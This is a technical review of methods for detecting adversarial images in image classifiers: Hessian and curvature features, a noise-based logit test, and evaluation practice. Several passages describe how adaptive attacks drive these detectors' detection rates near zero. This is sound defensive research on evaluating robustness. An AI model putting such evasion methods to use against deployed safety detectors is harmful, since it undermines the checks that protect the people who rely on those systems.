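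The AUC can also hide large differences between detectors, because it averages over false-alarm rates too high for practical use. Suppose one detector scores 80% of adversarial images higher than any clean image and can't tell the rest from clean ones. A second detector scores every adversarial image within the range of the top 20% of clean images and can't separate the two groups within that range. Both have an AUC of 0.9, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first detects 80% of adversarial images and the second only 5%.

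Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 99 adversarial images and 4,995 clean ones, so about 98% of the flagged images are clean.

Softmax confidence is an alternative to the eigenvalue that needs no second derivatives. In a two-class ReLU network whose margin gradient has the same length everywhere, ranking images from highest to lowest eigenvalue is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest confidence, so both detect adversarial images equally well. The eigenvalue can improve on confidence only if the length of the margin gradient differs between clean and adversarial images, the network has more than two classes, or its logits are curved functions of the input.

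### A detector that uses the input Hessian

Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, built a detector from two sets of features, one of which measures curvature. For this set, they compute the softmax term of the loss Hessian, Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, as a fast approximation to the whole matrix. Their classifier is VGG16, normally a ReLU network, so this term equals the whole Hessian and the detector doesn't need to know the label. They sum the absolute values of the matrix's entries and do the same for the loss Hessian with respect to the outputs of 12 ReLU layers, which gives 13 curvature numbers per image.

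The sum of absolute entries is not the top eigenvalue, and the two can rank images differently. If the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue λ with unit eigenvector u, its entry in row i and column j is λuᵢuⱼ, so the sum is

λ(Σᵢ|uᵢ|)²

The factor that multiplies λ is 1 if u lies on a single pixel value and 3,072 if it spreads evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. With λ = 25, the sum can range from 25 to 76,800. This feature therefore partly measures how widely the curved direction spreads over the image.

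The other set of features does not depend on the classifier. Cheng and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the training images vary least, and record each new image's position along 32 of them. Clean images all have similar positions along these directions, so a small perturbation is easy to detect.

The detector learns from clean images only, which is what "attack-agnostic" in the title means. The term doesn't mean that the detector withstands every attack. In its best version, the detector estimates how densely the features of clean images fill the region around a new image's features, and it flags images in sparse regions. It can therefore flag an image for unusually low curvature as well as for unusually high curvature.

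| Features | AUC on CIFAR-10 over eight attacks |
|---|---|
| Curvature only, 13 numbers | 0.860 |
| Low-variation directions only, 32 numbers | 0.885 |
| Low-variation directions and the input Hessian | 0.936 |
| All 45 numbers | 0.949 |

The single number from the input Hessian raised the AUC by 0.051, and the 12 layers added only 0.013 more. The complete detector reached an AUC of 0.897 on CIFAR-100 and 0.946 on SVHN.

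Detection varied between attacks, which the overall figure does not show. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was at least 0.999 for FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative attack, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. It was 0.943 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 0.846 for DeepFool, which looks for the shortest path to the nearest decision boundary, and 0.825 for an attack that changes one pixel. The AUC for AutoAttack was 0.989, but its limit was 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255, and a change of that size is easy to see.

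DeepFool images are among the hardest to detect, but they should be among the easiest if detection relied mainly on high curvature near the boundary. The near-perfect scores for FGSM and PGD may be due more to the low-variation directions, since these attacks change nearly every pixel. Cheng and colleagues report each feature's separate contribution only for all attacks together, so their results can't show whether this is so.

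They also added random noise to the clean images. Such noise rarely changes a label, so it shouldn't trigger an alarm. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 lowered the AUC from 0.949 to 0.867, and noise of 32/255 lowered it to 0.784, so a grainy photograph is more likely than a clean one to cause a false alarm. In another test, the attacker made the adversarial images with a ResNet-18 instead of the VGG16 that the detector protects. The overall AUC fell only to 0.914, but the AUC for DeepFool fell to 0.590. Some of those DeepFool images may not have fooled VGG16, because the smallest change that fools one network often fails on another.

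Cheng and colleagues searched over the detector's settings and reported the best result, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic. The larger limitation is that all eight attacks were standard ones aimed at the classifier alone, so the scores apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

### Detectors that use the bend of the boundary

Fawzi and colleagues use the average curvature of the margins both to detect adversarial images and to guess their original labels. The detection score is the average over all rival classes. The curvature should be measured at the nearest point on the boundary, but finding that point for every image is slow, so they compute it at the image itself and assume that the boundary is close.

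At the best threshold, the detector was more than 95% accurate against DeepFool images for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. It needs no training on adversarial images and no change to the classifier. Detection became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two and five times as long, as expected if the image is then too far from the boundary for the approximation to hold. They suggest combining the method with other detectors, which tend to have most trouble with very small perturbations. In their ROC plot, "true positives" are clean images that the detector correctly accepts, the reverse of the usual convention.

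Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measure a closely related quantity by adding noise to the image. For each class other than the predicted one, they compute how much its logit gains on the predicted class's logit, averaged over many noise draws. They standardise this gain using its mean and standard deviation on clean images for that pair of classes, and flag the image if any standardised gain exceeds its threshold. For weak Gaussian noise, the average gain is the shift s²T/2 from the recovery formula, so the test estimates the margin's average curvature.

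| Data and network | Attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD, limit 8/255 | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | PGD, limit 8/255 | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | PGD, L2 limit | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, five networks | PGD, limit 2/255 | 99.6–99.9% | 0.3–1.9% |

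A second-stage classifier, trained on the same gains, guesses the original label. It raised the WideResNet's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

Unusual closeness to the boundary doesn't explain these detection rates. Roth and colleagues measured an average L2 distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37 for PGD images and 0.27 for clean images. Noise moved the logits of the PGD images towards the original class, but usually by less than the adversarial class's lead, so it didn't restore the original label. Detection only requires a gain larger than clean images show.

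### What the noise test responds to

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, split the test's score into two parts. The gain equals the predicted class's lead without noise minus its average lead with noise. An image can therefore score highly because noise easily overturns its label, or because its lead was abnormally large to begin with. Suppose the threshold is 0.3:

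| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, just past the boundary | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial, far past the boundary | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack tends to produce images like those in the second row, and PGD tends to produce images like those in the third. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the test detects side effects of particular attacks. An adversarial image need not have an abnormally small or large lead.

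*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019), a replication, supports this reading. It used a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with pixel values from −1 to 1, and an attack that pushed the target class's lead as high as 50. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detected 96.6% of attacked images with a noise level of 0.1, but only 38.2% with a noise level of 0.01. With a noise level of 10, it detected 96.9%, even though that much noise drives about 92% of the pixels to one end of the range or the other. Almost nothing of the original image remains, so the noisy logits can hardly depend on it, and the test is probably measuring only the lead without noise, in other words an excess of confidence.

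### Results against informed attackers

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Roth and colleagues tried one on their own test, searching for images that remain adversarial on average under the test's noise. The detection rate for the WideResNet fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 4.5%. They called the remaining detection rate "remarkably high".

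Two other groups then brought the detection rate close to zero. Hosseini and colleagues designed an attack that fooled the classifier on more than 99% of images, and the test detected at most 2.2% of the adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Tramèr and colleagues used the released code, and their attack always fooled the classifier, with a detection rate of 0%. In both cases the test flagged adversarial images less often than clean ones.

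Hosseini and colleagues also tried to build a better detector from the same information. They trained a small neural network to recognise adversarial images from the classifier's logits with and without noise, and later retrained it on images from their own attack.

| Detector, at 5% false alarms | Attack it was meant to detect | Attack designed against it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise test of Roth and colleagues | 99.9% | 2.2% |
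| Neural network on the logits | 100% | 1.6% |
| The same, trained on the new attack's images | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| The same, after 25 rounds of attack and retraining | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The first two rows use a noise level of 0.1. Each round of retraining improved detection of the attacks already seen but gave almost no protection against the next one. This is strong evidence against detectors that rely on logits and noise, at least for ordinarily trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues expect their attack on the test to be less effective on adversarially trained classifiers, and leave open how well the test would work on those classifiers.

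The detector in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, which requires an image to be both stable under noise and close to a decision boundary, also failed. Tramèr and colleagues created adversarial images that passed both checks, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet without the detector flagging any of them.

Noise also fails as a way to correct labels when the attacker expects it. Dziedzic and Krishnan made adversarial images against one noise or compression defence and tested them against the others, allowing the attacker a single adaptive step. Accuracy on images made against Laplace noise was 23.8% under a Gaussian-noise defence, 39.15% under uniform noise and 46.7% under Laplace noise itself. Noise had restored about 85% accuracy against attackers who ignored the defence. The paper's text gives 23.8% as the maximum for random defences, but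 its table contradicts this. With unlimited adaptive steps, accuracy fell to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all the original papers had already tested an adaptive attack. One detector was made of adversarially trained networks, and its stronger version still kept 37% robust accuracy at a 5% false-alarm rate, down from the 55% originally measured. Ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37%.

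The general picture has not changed since. An appendix to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews past defences, from the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017 to the thirteen defences of 2020. It describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new proposal, and finds no defence that combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness for current systems that process images and text. The paper includes no new tests of curvature detectors, so it is evidence about the field as a whole rather than about any particular detector.

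### A low eigenvalue doesn't clear an image

A detector that uses only the top eigenvalue can't always tell a correctly classified image from a misclassified one. In a two-class ReLU network, the eigenvalue p(1 − p)‖∇m‖² is the same whether the network is 99% confident in the correct class or the wrong one, if the margin gradient has the same length. Neither a threshold nor a rule that flags eigenvalues outside a normal range can then separate the two images.

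The usual perturbation limits let an attacker push an image more than far enough past the decision boundary to bring the eigenvalue back to its clean value. Suppose the clean image has a margin of 4.6, the margin is linear with a gradient of length 10, and the entries of the gradient follow a bell curve. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 can then lower the margin by about 14, to −9.3, which is about twice as far past the boundary as the attacker needs to go. The images misclassified most confidently look the safest because they have the smallest eigenvalues.

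A detector that flags high eigenvalues also catches unaltered images near the decision boundary, so it mostly finds images the network is unsure about. That can be useful for sending difficult cases to a person, but it is a different task from finding tampered images.

### What a credible detection claim reports

A paper that claims to detect adversarial images should report the exact score, the threshold and the data used to choose the threshold. Choosing the threshold on the test images makes the result too optimistic. Besides the AUC, the paper should report the detection rate at one or two low false-alarm rates, such as 1% and 0.1%, and use enough clean images to measure those rates. With 1,000 clean images, a false-alarm rate of 1% means ten false alarms, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and a rate of 0.1% means only one.

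An evaluation should report separate false alarm rates for non-adversarial images that are noisy, misclassified or classified with low confidence. It should also include softmax confidence as a baseline, tested on the same images. If a detector combines curvature with other features, comparing its AUC with and without curvature shows how much curvature adds, as it did for the detector of Cheng and colleagues.

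A results table should list each attack separately, with its perturbation limit and several levels of attack confidence, because an average can hide an attack that the detector misses. It should include only images that fool the classifier, and state how many did. Otherwise, failed attacks can be counted as successful detections or missed attacks.

A detector should be evaluated mainly with an adaptive attack on the classifier and detector together. Tramèr and colleagues recommend designing this attack by hand for the particular defence and using attacks from earlier papers only as a sanity check, since one can always build a weak defence that stops a given attack. AutoAttack is unsuitable as the main attack because it doesn't apply directly to defences that detect and reject images. The evaluation should report the share of images that are misclassified and not flagged under the attack.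 This share is about 97% for the noise test under the attack of Hosseini and colleagues.
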